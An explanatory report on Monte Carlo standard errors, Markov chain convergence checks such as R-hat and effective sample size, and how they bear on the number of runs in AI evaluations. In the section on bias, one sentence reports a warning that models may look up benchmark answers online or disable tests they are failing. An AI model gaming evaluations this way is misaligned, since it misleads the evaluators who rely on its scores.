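# Monte Carlo error and convergence tests as a guide to how well an AI evaluation has been sampled

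## What an evaluation samples and what Monte Carlo error measures

An AI evaluation gives an AI system questions or tasks and scores its attempts according to a rule. Developers, governments and independent testers run evaluations to find out what a model can do and whether it behaves dangerously. A language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so an evaluation score is an estimate based on a limited number of random attempts. Physicists and statisticians have worked with such estimates since the 1940s under the name of Monte Carlo methods, and have developed standard ways to judge how far an estimate may be from the true value.

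### Runs, suites and graders

Organisations name the parts of an evaluation differently. In this report, a *run* is one freshly generated answer to one question, together with its score. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this a "trial" in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A *question* may be a one-line prompt, a mathematics problem, or a programming job that takes an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) hours to finish. The *suite* is the full set of questions, and a *suite run* is one pass over all of them.

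The *grader* turns an answer into a score. For programming tasks it is often a program. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, a repair succeeds only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that already passed still do. A person or a second language model usually grades free-form answers. Model graders cost less than people, but Anthropic lists non-determinism among their weaknesses, so the same answer can get a different score the second time it is graded. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing model graders' scores with human judgements on a representative sample. In the simplest case, a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the suite's score is the average.

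Answers vary mainly because models generate text partly by chance. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, and at a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token. One different token early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different final answer.

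Runs at temperature zero can differ, although in theory they should be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering analysis from an AI company, traces most of this variation to server load. Computers round long numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size, which depends on how many people are using the service, changes the order of the additions inside the model. A slightly different sum can change which token ranks highest. Even so, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of research for the machine-learning conference ICLR, evaluators often treat models as deterministic, as if one run were enough.

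### The score as a Monte Carlo estimate

In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness, and he wondered how likely a hand of Canfield was to come out successfully. In a recollection printed in Los Alamos Science (1987), he describes spending a long time on combinatorial calculations and then asking whether it might be more practical to lay the cards out a hundred times and count the wins. The same method would work for the paths of neutrons, which were just as hard to calculate exactly. *Hitting the Jackpot* (Summerscales, 2023) recounts how John von Neumann, Robert Richtmyer and Nick Metropolis developed the idea at Los Alamos, where it was first used in the design of the hydrogen bomb.

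An evaluation closely follows Ulam's method. A model's true success rate on a question is the share of successes in an endless series of runs. Nobody can work out that rate by inspecting the model, so the evaluator estimates it by running the question a number of times and counting the successes.

The count will be off by some amount. Flegal, Haran and Jones (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, define the *Monte Carlo error* as the difference between the estimate and the exact value, and point out that nobody can know it without knowing the exact value. We can estimate its typical size, the *Monte Carlo standard error*, which is how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the exercise with fresh random draws.

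### Standard error when runs are independent

The simplest formula for that scatter requires the draws to be *independent and identically distributed*. Draws are identically distributed if they all come from the same source under the same conditions. For an evaluation, this means the same model, the same settings and the same way of choosing the question. Draws are independent if the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Ulam's hands meet both conditions if the player shuffles properly.

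The *variance* of a score is its average squared distance from its mean. For a score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the mean is p and the variance works out as p(1−p). When n scores are independent their variances add, so the sum has variance n·p(1−p). Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1−p)/n. The *standard error* is the square root of that:

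standard error = √( p(1−p) / n )

If 200 of 1,000 independent runs succeed, the estimate of p is 0.2, or 20%. Its standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

Averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve closely, and about 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. This gives a 95% *confidence interval* of 20% ± 2.5 points, or 17.5% to 22.5%. The 95% describes the procedure: if many evaluators repeated the exercise, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate. (The approximation breaks down when successes or failures are very few. With no successes at all the formula returns a standard error of zero, and evaluators need exact intervals instead.)

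The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. HumanEval, a Python coding suite, has 164 questions, and a score of 84% from one run of each has a standard error of almost 3 points. On the 5,000 questions of the mathematics suite MATH, a score of 65% has a standard error of 0.7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beneath every score, as researchers in other sciences do. The formula can also help set a sample size in advance. For their review of published articles in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2019) chose a sample of 100 so that no percentage they reported would have a standard error above 5 points, the formula's value in the worst case of p = 0.5.

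The calculation uses only p and n, so it produces an answer whether or not the runs were independent. The 1,000 runs above might have been one attempt at each of 1,000 questions or 500 attempts at each of two.

### Two target quantities

Suppose a suite has just two questions, A and B, and an evaluator runs each 500 times. The model succeeds 190 times on A (38%) and 10 times on B (2%), which again gives 200 successes in 1,000 runs, a score of 20%. The score's precision depends on the *target quantity*, the quantity it is meant to estimate.

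The evaluator may want to estimate the model's mean on this exact suite, which is the average of its true success rates on A and B. With 500 independent runs for each rate, the standard error is half of √(0.38 × 0.62 / 500 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or about 1.1 percentage points, so the runs estimate this mean well.

Another possible target is the model's mean over the wider population of questions that A and B are imagined to come from. For this the evaluator has only two observations, 38% and 2%, and the standard error of their average is 18 points. Because two values give such a poor idea of the spread, statisticians also replace the multiplier 1.96 with 12.7, which makes the interval wider than the whole scale from 0% to 100%. These two results don't rule out a success rate of 95% on a third question. Running A and B a million times each would shrink the 1.1 points to almost nothing but leave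 the 18 points where they are. Miller warns against treating all the repeated answers as one large sample. Two answers to the same question share that question's difficulty, so they are not independent draws from the wider population.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a suite ("benchmark accuracy") from accuracy on questions of the same kind ("generalized accuracy"), and compares the two on results from 22 language models. On GPQA-Diamond, a suite of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could be confident that one model was better at these questions and still not know which would be better at others like them. When the target is the exact suite, the usual standard error across questions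 is too large, because it includes variation from the choice of questions.

There is some disagreement about which target is right. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues that the average over all possible questions is what matters, because it reflects the model's underlying skill. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on measuring AI, makes a similar case, arguing that people report that a model answered 430 of 500 questions correctly because they expect the result to hold beyond those 500. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) deliberately estimates accuracy on a fixed bank of questions instead, so it needs no assumption about where the questions came from.

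Miller describes the wider population of questions as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". People write benchmark questions or collect them from exams and websites rather than drawing them at random, so a confidence interval for the wider mean is reliable only to the extent that the suite resembles a random draw. A team checking that a new version of its product still passes last month's tests needs to estimate performance only on that exact suite. But a claim that a model cannot help with some dangerous task concerns requests that nobody has written down yet, so the evaluator has little choice but to aim at the wider population and defend the assumption that the suite resembles a random draw from it.

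### Sampling error and bias

Sampling error is the error that comes from drawing a finite number of samples, and it shrinks as more are drawn. *Bias* is a gap between the target and the value the estimates centre on, and more samples of the same kind don't change it.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 20%, and the grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten. With enough runs, the score will settle at 18%. After 1,000 independent runs, a typical 95% interval is 15.6% to 20.4%, which still contains the true rate. After 100,000 runs, it is 17.8% to 18.2%, which excludes the true rate, so the narrower interval is more misleading. Morris and colleagues describe the same effect in statistical simulations, where intervals close in on the wrong value as the data grow.

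This can happen in many ways in an evaluation. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, where a task might require a script without specifying where to save it, while the grader checks only one location. An agent can fail such a task every time even if its script works. Other defects raise scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of models that look up benchmark answers online or disable the tests they are failing.

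Lowering a model's temperature to reduce noise can bias its score. Miller considers a set of true-or-false questions for which the model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly between one third and one, giving a mean score of 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, which is correct on three quarters of the questions, so the mean rises to 75%. For an evaluator who wants to measure performance at temperature 1, using temperature zero makes each answer repeatable but overstates the score by 8 percentage points.

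A small sample can also make an unbiased method look biased. *How to check a simulation study* describes a method that should have been unbiased but seemed to be off by 0.094 after 100 repetitions. The Monte Carlo standard error was 0.049, so the result was within two standard errors of zero and compatible with no bias. Detecting a real bias of that size would take about 1,000 repetitions. Without the standard error, someone might have searched the program for a fault.

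### Why Monte Carlo results needed checks

Researchers who use Monte Carlo methods have often left out the standard error. Flegal and colleagues reviewed the 2006 issues of three leading statistics journals and found 39 papers that relied on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a widely used type of Monte Carlo method. Three directly addressed the Monte Carlo error in their results. Morris and colleagues found that 93 of 100 simulation studies did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors.

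The error formula √(p(1−p)/n) assumes independent samples, but in many problems in physics and statistics nobody knows how to draw them from the distribution of interest. Researchers usually use a *Markov chain* instead, a sequence of random states in which the program draws each state using only the one before it. Neighbouring states tend to resemble each other, so a thousand of them can hold far less information than a thousand independent draws, and the formula then gives too small an error. Correlated samples can also produce smooth results that mislead people about their accuracy, as Ambegaokar and Troyer (2009) show in *Estimating errors reliably in Monte Carlo simulations of the Ehrenfest model*.

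A chain's starting point can also affect the estimate. Flegal and colleagues used a chain to estimate a quantity whose exact value is 2. From a sensible starting point, 1,000 steps gave 2.003 with a standard error of 0.055. From a starting point far out in the tail, the same program and number of steps gave 13.06 with a standard error of 11.01. Without the standard error, a reader could not have known that none of the digits in 13.06 were trustworthy.

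Difficulties like these led to a set of checks on whether a chain has run long enough, including measures of autocorrelation (how strongly nearby samples resemble each other) and R-hat, which compares several chains. AI evaluators have no comparably settled set of checks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells them to run several trials per question, weigh the number of trials against the budget, and report uncertainty. Unlike the steps of a chain, evaluation runs usually start afresh, but they may share a question, a grader or a server. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a given Monte Carlo check will show whether a capability or safety evaluation has been sampled enough.

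## How Markov chain Monte Carlo checks its own samples

Researchers use a Markov chain when they can compare the probabilities of two states but cannot draw states directly. Suppose a model of a distant planet has ten unknown quantities, such as its mass and orbital period, and an astronomer wants to know which combinations are probable given the telescope data. The astronomer can calculate a number proportional to the probability of any one combination, but must divide it by the total over all combinations to get the probability itself. A grid with 100 values for each of ten quantities has 10²⁰ points, far too many to add up (Ting, 2025, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*).

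### Accepting and rejecting moves

Nick Metropolis and four colleagues at Los Alamos published a way round this in 1953, when they simulated a liquid in equilibrium with its gas. According to Geyer, in *Introduction to MCMC*, physicists and chemists came to use the method widely, but few statisticians knew of it before 1990. The program repeats four steps:

1. From the current state x, propose a nearby state y at random. The rule must be as likely to propose y from x as x from y.
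2. Calculate the ratio p(y)/p(x), where p is the target probability. The unknown total is the same for both states, so it cancels.
3. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to y. Otherwise, move to y with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay at x if the move fails.
4. Record the current state, even if it is the same as before.

A target with only two states shows why this works. Suppose state A is three times as probable as state B, and the program always proposes the other state. A chain at B always moves to A, and a chain at A moves to B one time in three. If there are 300 chains at A and 100 at B, the split matches the target. On the next step, about 100 chains move from A to B and all 100 at B move to A, so the split stays at about 300 and 100. Statisticians call this condition *detailed balance*, which means that the flow between every pair of states is equal in both directions. Under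 detailed balance, the chain's distribution stays at the target once it matches it.

In 1970 W. K. Hastings extended the method to proposals that favour one direction. In his version, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, the program keeps the flows equal by multiplying the ratio in step 2 by the chance of proposing the reverse move, divided by the chance of proposing the move itself. For example, if it proposes y from x twice as often as x from y, it halves the ratio.

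The size of the proposed moves affects how quickly the chain covers the target. A program that proposes tiny moves accepts nearly all of them, but the chain moves through the target slowly. Huge moves mostly land in improbable regions, so the program rejects them and records the same state repeatedly. Ting gives 20% to 40% as the most efficient acceptance rate for simple random proposals.

### Starting points and burn-in

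A chain's early states depend on where it starts. If all 400 chains in the two-state example start at B, the average number at B after each of the next five steps is 0, 133, 89, 104 and 99. The count settles near 100, but an average that includes the first few steps is biased. The two-state chain settles within a handful of steps, but in the example from Flegal and colleagues, a start far out in the tail still distorted an average over 1,000 steps.

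The usual remedy is to discard the early part of the chain as *burn-in*, or warm-up, but statisticians disagree about how much to discard. Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*, drop the first half of every chain. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, considers 1% or 2% enough in most cases. Flegal and colleagues see no need for burn-in if the starting point is reasonable.

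When a chain is much longer than the time it takes to settle, the bias from its starting point hardly matters. The early states add a roughly fixed amount to the sum, so the bias in the average of n states shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Discarding the first half of the chain is a precaution for people who don't know whether their chain is long enough.

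### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

Even after burn-in, each state resembles the one before it. The *autocorrelation* at lag k, written ρₖ, is the correlation between values k steps apart. It is 1 at lag 0 and usually falls towards 0 as k grows.

To find out what this does to an average, start with its variance. The variance of a sum of n values is the sum of the covariances of all n² pairs. (A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations.) If every value has variance σ², a pair k steps apart has covariance σ²ρₖ. There are n pairs in which a value meets itself, and 2(n−k) pairs at each lag k, counting both orders. Dividing by n² gives

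variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [ 1 + 2 × the sum over k of (1 − k/n)·ρₖ ]

In a long chain, k/n is close to zero at every lag where ρₖ still matters, so the bracket becomes 1 + 2 × the sum of the autocorrelations. The mean of independent draws would have variance σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent draws that would be equally precise:

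effective sample size = n / ( 1 + 2 × the sum of ρₖ over all lags k ≥ 1 )

The standard test case is a first-order autoregressive chain, in which each value is the previous value multiplied by ρ, plus fresh random noise. Its autocorrelation at lag k is ρᵏ, which sums to ρ/(1−ρ) over all positive lags. With ρ = 0.9 the sum is 9 and the denominator is 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, so 10,000 draws are equivalent to about 526 independent draws. The formula for independent draws would understate the standard error by a factor of √19, or about 4.4. In Geyer's example ρ is 0.99, so the denominator is 199 and 10,000 draws are equivalent to about 50 independent draws.

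Autocorrelation can also make an estimate more precise. In the two-state chain, a visit to B always leads straight back to A, so neighbouring values are negatively correlated (ρ = −1/3). The denominator is then one half, and 10,000 steps estimate B's share as precisely as 20,000 independent draws. The *Effective sample size* page in the manual for Stan, a widely used program that fits statistical models, notes that some modern samplers produce negatively correlated sequences. Each effective sample size applies to only one quantity. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) stresses that a chain can give a precise mean but a poor estimate of a rare extreme.

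Some researchers *thin* a chain, keeping perhaps every tenth draw, to reduce the correlation between those that remain. Thinning the chain with ρ = 0.9 leaves 1,000 draws with a correlation of 0.35 between neighbours, equivalent to about 483 independent draws. The full chain was equivalent to 526, so thinning saves storage and loses little precision. But Geyer proved that for reversible chains, which satisfy detailed balance, discarding draws makes the estimate less precise whenever keeping them takes no extra resources.

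### Estimating the error from the chain

Researchers don't know the true autocorrelations, so they estimate them from the same chain. The estimates at long lags are mostly noise, because the true values there are close to zero and fewer pairs of samples are available. The sum of all the estimates therefore stays noisy however long the chain runs. In a reversible chain, the sum of two adjacent autocorrelations (lags 0 and 1, lags 2 and 3, and so on) is always positive. A negative estimate of such a sum must be due to noise, so Geyer's method stops adding when it reaches one. Stan uses a refinement of this rule.

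The *batch means* method doesn't require estimating autocorrelations. The researcher cuts the chain into *a* equal batches of successive draws, averages each batch, and treats the averages as independent. The standard error of the overall mean is then the standard deviation of the batch averages divided by √*a*. This works if the batches are much longer than the lag at which correlation fades. With a fixed number of batches, the error estimate never converges to the right value, so Flegal and colleagues recommend increasing both the number of batches and their length as the chain grows, for example by making each batch √*n* draws long in a chain of *n* draws.

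For 10,000 draws, this rule gives 100 batches of 100. In the chain with ρ = 0.9, draws 100 steps apart are practically uncorrelated, and the standard error is only about 5% too small. In the chain with ρ = 0.99, draws 100 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.37, so the means of neighbouring batches are correlated and the standard error is about 40% too small. Batch means are therefore least accurate for slow chains, where a reliable error estimate matters most. Geyer advises looking at the autocorrelations first when a chain is unfamiliar.

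When the chain is short, even good methods give confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. Geyer simulated 200 autoregressive chains with ρ = 0.98, each with 10,000 draws, equivalent to about 100 independent ones. Geyer then computed 95% confidence intervals for the mean using six methods, three based on autocorrelations and three on batch means. Depending on the method, the intervals contained the true value between 87.5% and 91% of the time. With 200 chains, these percentages have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even the best method fell short of 95% by more than chance would explain. Geyer calls this run length typical of actual practice.

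*Estimating the Effective Sample Size for an inverse problem in subsurface flows* (2024) recommends against using effective sample size on complex models. One reason it gives is that, on autoregressive chains, the variance of the estimated effective sample size grew in proportion to the number of draws, n. But the relative error still shrinks as n increases, because the standard deviation grows only as √n while the effective sample size grows as n. The paper's stronger evidence comes from a real problem, working out how easily fluid flows through rock from scattered pressure readings. Standard estimators disagreed there on the order of magnitude of the effective sample size, so an estimate of 500 from a slow chain might correspond to a true value of 50.

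### Comparing several chains with R-hat

Everything so far uses a single chain, and a chain that has covered only part of the target can't reveal what it has missed. Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences*, proposed running several chains from widely scattered starting points and checking whether they end up in agreement. Their statistic, now called R-hat, compares two variances. For M chains of n draws each:

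- W, the within-chain variance, is the average of the chains' own variances, each calculated with divisor n−1.
- B, the between-chain variance, is n times the variance of the chain means, calculated with divisor M−1.

R-hat = √( [ ((n−1)/n)·W + B/n ] / W )

The expression in square brackets estimates the variance of the target from all the chains together. If the starting points are more spread out than the target, this estimate is too large until the chains converge. W is too small until then, because no single chain has covered the whole target. Both estimates approach the same value as the chains grow longer, and R-hat falls towards 1.

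Suppose two chains each produce 100 draws that are either 0 or 1, and their means are 0.1 and 0.5. The variances are (100/99) × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0909 and (100/99) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2525, so W, their average, is 0.1717. The means lie 0.2 on either side of their average, so their variance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and B is 8. The expression in brackets is 0.99 × 0.1717 + 0.08 = 0.25, and R-hat is √(0.25/0.1717), or about 1.21. Ting divides by M and n instead of M−1 and n−1, which gives 1.11 for the same data, so anyone comparing R-hat with a threshold needs to know which version the software uses.

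For many years the accepted threshold for R-hat was 1.1. Gelman and Rubin interpreted R-hat as the factor by which an interval might still shrink if the chains ran forever, so at 1.1, running them longer would narrow the interval only slightly. But 1.1 allows considerable disagreement between chains. Two long chains stay below it if their means are less than about 0.65 within-chain standard deviations apart. A threshold of 1.01 reduces the permitted gap to 0.2 standard deviations.

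R-hat also doesn't measure Monte Carlo error. Flegal and colleagues point out that both parts of the ratio estimate the spread of the target distribution, not how far the sample mean may be from the true mean. They prefer to stop a simulation when its standard error is small enough. Vehtari and colleagues accept part of this argument. They require two checks, using R-hat to judge whether the chains have mixed and effective sample size to judge whether there are enough draws.

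### Ranks, tails and a stricter threshold

The current version of R-hat came about partly by accident. According to *Maybe it's time to let the old ways die* (2019), a blog post by one of the researchers, the team had only meant to finish an old paper documenting how Stan calculates R-hat, but then Aki Vehtari found a way to make the statistic fail.

Two chains that both drift steadily from 0 to 1 have the same mean, so the original R-hat formula doesn't detect the drift. An existing fix, *split R-hat*, cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains. This reveals the drift because the early halves differ from the late ones.

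Vehtari and colleagues showed that split R-hat still misses other failures. They ran four chains of 1,000 draws, one of them deliberately spoiled, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. In one test, they gave the spoiled chain a third of the variance of the others, as if it had never reached the tails. The chains' means still agreed, and R-hat stayed well below 1.1 every time. In another, they used a distribution with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite, and shifted one chain by two units. The extreme values inflated W enough to hide the shift, and R-hat was again close to 1.

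The revised version of R-hat makes two changes. *Rank normalisation* pools the draws from all the chains, replaces each draw with its rank, and converts the ranks into values that follow a bell curve. Only the rank of an extreme draw then matters, so a few extreme draws can't dominate the calculation. *Folding* replaces each draw with its distance from the pooled median before the ranking. A chain stuck near the middle has unusually small distances, so a difference in spread becomes a difference in means, which R-hat can detect. The software calculates R-hat with and without folding and reports the larger value.

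They split effective sample size in a similar way. *Bulk effective sample size* uses the rank-normalised draws and measures how well the chains have sampled the centre of the distribution. *Tail effective sample size* concerns the values that cut off the lowest and highest 5%. For each cut-off, the program marks every draw as 1 if it falls below and 0 if not, then calculates the effective sample size of that sequence. It reports the smaller of the two results. Chains often sample the tails less efficiently than the centre, which matters when reporting a 90% interval.

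The threshold also changed. An older section of the Stan manual, *Notation for samples, chains, and draws*, repeats the advice to run chains until every R-hat is below 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues recommend 1.01, because they had seen R-hat dip below 1.1 long before convergence. This can happen if all the chains first move quickly to the centre of the distribution and only later spread out, so they agree for a while before they have sampled the target. The 1.01 threshold makes such false passes much rarer.

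Vehtari and colleagues also ask for an effective sample size above 400. R-hat depends on estimated variances, which are unreliable if the chains contain too little information, so they want at least 50 effective draws from each half-chain, or 400 across the eight halves of four chains. With 400 effective draws, the standard error of a mean is a twentieth of the distribution's standard deviation. Both numbers come from experience and simulations rather than a theorem. Vehtari and colleagues describe them as first checks to adapt to the problem, and say the new R-hat "can be defeated too".

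### One long chain or several

In the same 1992 issue of *Statistical Science*, Gelman and Rubin argued for dividing a fixed amount of computing time among several chains, while Geyer argued for using it all on one long chain.

Gelman and Rubin's best evidence came from the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet. They used a 100 by 100 grid of sites, each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours. They sampled it with a Gibbs sampler, a Markov chain that redraws one site at a time given all the others, and tracked a measure of how well neighbours agreed. In theory, this measure has a mean near 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. One chain started from a random arrangement and another from perfect alignment, and both ran for 2,000 steps. Each appeared to settle, but at a different value, so someone who saw only one chain would have reported a precise but wrong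 answer. The chains disagreed because they moved very slowly, not because they were trapped at separate peaks, since the target had only one.

Geyer replied that no valid conclusion can come from chains that are too short, and that one chain is sufficient if it is long enough. Running several chains also wastes steps, because each chain must repeat the burn-in. If burn-in takes 500 steps, one chain of 10,000 steps leaves 9,500 usable draws, whereas ten chains of 1,000 leave 5,000. Geyer agreed that disagreement between chains proves they are too short, but warned that "no comfort should be taken from the agreement of multiple runs".

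His example was the "witch's hat", a distribution with a wide, flat brim and a narrow peak. A Gibbs sampler can jump from the brim to the peak only when all but one of the coordinates are already within the peak's range. If the peak spans a tenth of each coordinate's range, then in ten dimensions nine coordinates must fall within it by chance, which happens about once in a billion attempts. Many short chains from scattered starting points would all stay on the brim and agree almost perfectly.

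Geyer also reran an example of Gelman and Rubin's for a million steps to show that a warning from their method had been a false alarm. The long chain showed no sign of trouble. Just before publication, Geyer discovered that the example had been set up wrongly. The probabilities had an infinite total, so there was no distribution for the chain to converge to. A chain started at an extreme value did reveal the problem, but Geyer noted that someone would probably have had to be looking for it. The episode is evidence against relying on one long chain, but it gives little support for running several ordinary ones, because starting points chosen without suspicion might also have missed the fault.

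The argument was still going in 2010. In a handbook chapter, Geyer advised people who know nothing about a chain's inner workings to run it for a very long time. *A centipede many times over* (2010), a post on Gelman's blog, replied that an expert like Geyer may know in advance which plots will show a problem, but people who fit models with thousands of unknown quantities can't study thousands of plots.

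Practice has since moved towards several chains. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four by default, partly because most computers can run four in the time it takes to run one, which weakens the argument about wasted burn-in. In *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, Margossian and Gelman (2023) treat the number of chains as one of three settings to choose, along with the lengths of the warm-up and sampling phases. But Geyer's warning about agreement between chains still holds, since none of the revisions to R-hat can detect a region that every chain has missed.

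### False convergence

Every check can pass while the answer is wrong if the distribution has two separate peaks. Suppose 90% of the probability lies in a bell curve centred on 0 and 10% in another centred on 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The true mean is 1. Midway between the peaks, the density is about four millionths of its height at the main peak, so a chain that takes small steps will hardly ever cross from one peak to the other.

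If four chains all start near 0, they explore the main peak thoroughly and agree with each other, so R-hat is close to 1.00. After 400 effective draws, their mean is about 0 with a standard error of 0.05, which puts the estimate 20 standard errors from the truth. Running the chains longer makes this worse for a long time, because the standard error keeps shrinking around the wrong value until a chain reaches another peak. This is called *false convergence*. The diagnostics are correct, but only for the part of the distribution that the chains have visited.

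If one of the four chains starts near 10 instead, the chain means are 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the original formula gives an R-hat of about 5. The effective sample size also collapses. Vehtari and colleagues note that their version falls to roughly the number of separate peaks found, here two, while the same calculation on a single chain might give thousands. Both diagnostics reveal the problem, but neither corrects the estimate. The average over all four chains is still wrong, at 2.5, because a quarter of the chains ended up in a peak that holds a tenth of the probability. The researcher now knows that there are two peaks but not their relative sizes.

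Whether the test detects a small peak depends on where the chains start. If each chain has a 10% chance of starting near the peak, four chains will all miss it 66% of the time, and it takes 29 chains to bring that below 5%. The chance may be far lower for a peak that nobody suspects. Scattering the starting points improves the odds, but to know whether they are spread widely enough, a researcher needs to know roughly where the probability lies, which is often what the chain was meant to find out.

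Geyer thought the only sure test was to start with a related sampling problem that the chain is known to handle quickly, then move towards the real problem in small steps, checking at each step that the run is long enough. This test uses information from outside the chain being tested.

### How hard convergence is to certify

In *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) proved that there is almost certainly no efficient diagnostic that always detects a failure to converge. Their result covers every diagnostic, including those that inspect the chain's program as well as its output.

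The diagnostic's task is deliberately easy. It receives the exact rule by which the chain moves, the chain's starting state, a number of steps *t*, and a correct guarantee that the chain will converge by some later time. It only has to distinguish a chain that is already close to its target distribution after *t* steps from one that is still far from it after several times as many steps. Any answer is acceptable for cases in between. "Close" and "far" refer to *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

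Even so, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether two programs that turn random bits into outputs have nearly the same output distribution or very different ones. Computer scientists believe that no method can always do this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the diagnostic must confirm convergence from every starting state instead of one, the problem is harder still, and a polynomial-time method would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Without the guarantee of eventual convergence, it becomes as hard as the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

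These worst-case results show that no efficient diagnostic can be right about every chain, but R-hat may still be right about most of the chains people run. Researchers also usually lack the guarantee in the proof. Someone who knew that a chain converges within a million steps could run a million steps and skip the diagnostic. Bhatnagar and colleagues observe that for a chain with 2¹⁰⁰ states, nobody may know whether convergence takes 1,000 steps or 2⁵⁰.

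Mathematicians can sometimes prove how long a burn-in a particular chain needs. Hobert and Jones set out to explain how in *Honest Exploration of Intractable Probability Distributions via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*. The proof requires a detailed study of the individual chain, and they acknowledge that nobody attempts such a study in most practical applications.

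## Which parts of the theory carry over to evaluations

An evaluator can draw answers directly from a language model, and so does not need the Markov chains that researchers use when they cannot sample a distribution directly. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it, so software that draws the tokens one by one samples exactly from the model's distribution over answers. The tokens within an answer depend on each other, but the finished answer counts as a single draw.

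### Fresh runs of one prompt

Suppose an evaluator sends one prompt to an unchanged model ten times, starting a new conversation each time. Every run begins from the same text and uses fresh random numbers, and nothing carries over between runs. The runs are independent and identically distributed, so the formula √(p(1−p)/n) applies unchanged. The first run already comes from the right distribution, so there is no burn-in to discard. The autocorrelation is zero, so the effective sample size is ten.

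This argument depends on how the service works, which people who use a company's servers usually can't inspect. Runs are not independent if the server stores an answer and returns it to later requests, or if the model changes halfway through. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, checked for such effects in 14 models' answers to 99 programming problems, with five runs of each problem under each of two prompts. Averaged over the models, the success rates of the runs labelled 1 to 5 differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. On problems with mixed results, runs with neighbouring labels agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%, a gap that chance could explain.

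The labels did not record the order in which the servers processed the requests, so this check could not have detected gradual drift. It would also have missed a stored answer that the server returned all five times, because that looks the same as a perfectly consistent model. Zhou and colleagues advise anyone testing independence to timestamp the requests or interleave them deliberately. With timestamps, an evaluator can estimate the autocorrelation and check whether it is zero.

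### Runs that share a question

Most evaluations have many questions, and runs of the same question resemble each other. Survey statisticians call this *cluster sampling*. If interviewers visit 100 villages and question ten people in each, they learn less than they would from 1,000 people drawn from the whole country, because neighbours tend to have similar incomes and opinions. The questions in an evaluation correspond to the villages, and the runs to the people interviewed.

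Suppose an evaluator draws N questions independently from a wider population and runs each one R times. Two quantities determine the precision of the score:

- D, the between-question variance, is the variance of the model's true success rate from one question to another. (D is for difficulty.)
- L, the within-question variance, is the variance p(1−p) of a single run, averaged over questions. (L is for luck.)

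The average score on one question can differ from the population mean because the question is unusually easy or hard, which contributes a variance of D. It can also differ because the model was lucky or unlucky on those R runs. Averaging R independent runs divides their variance by R, so luck contributes L/R. The suite's score is the average of N independent question averages, which divides the total by N:

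variance of the score = (D + L/R) / N

More runs per question reduce only the luck term, while more questions reduce both.

When scores are 0 or 1, D and L add up to μ(1−μ), where μ is the mean score. The split can be very different for two suites with the same score. In an example from NIST, a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores varied less between questions. Repeated runs therefore help more on the logic questions.

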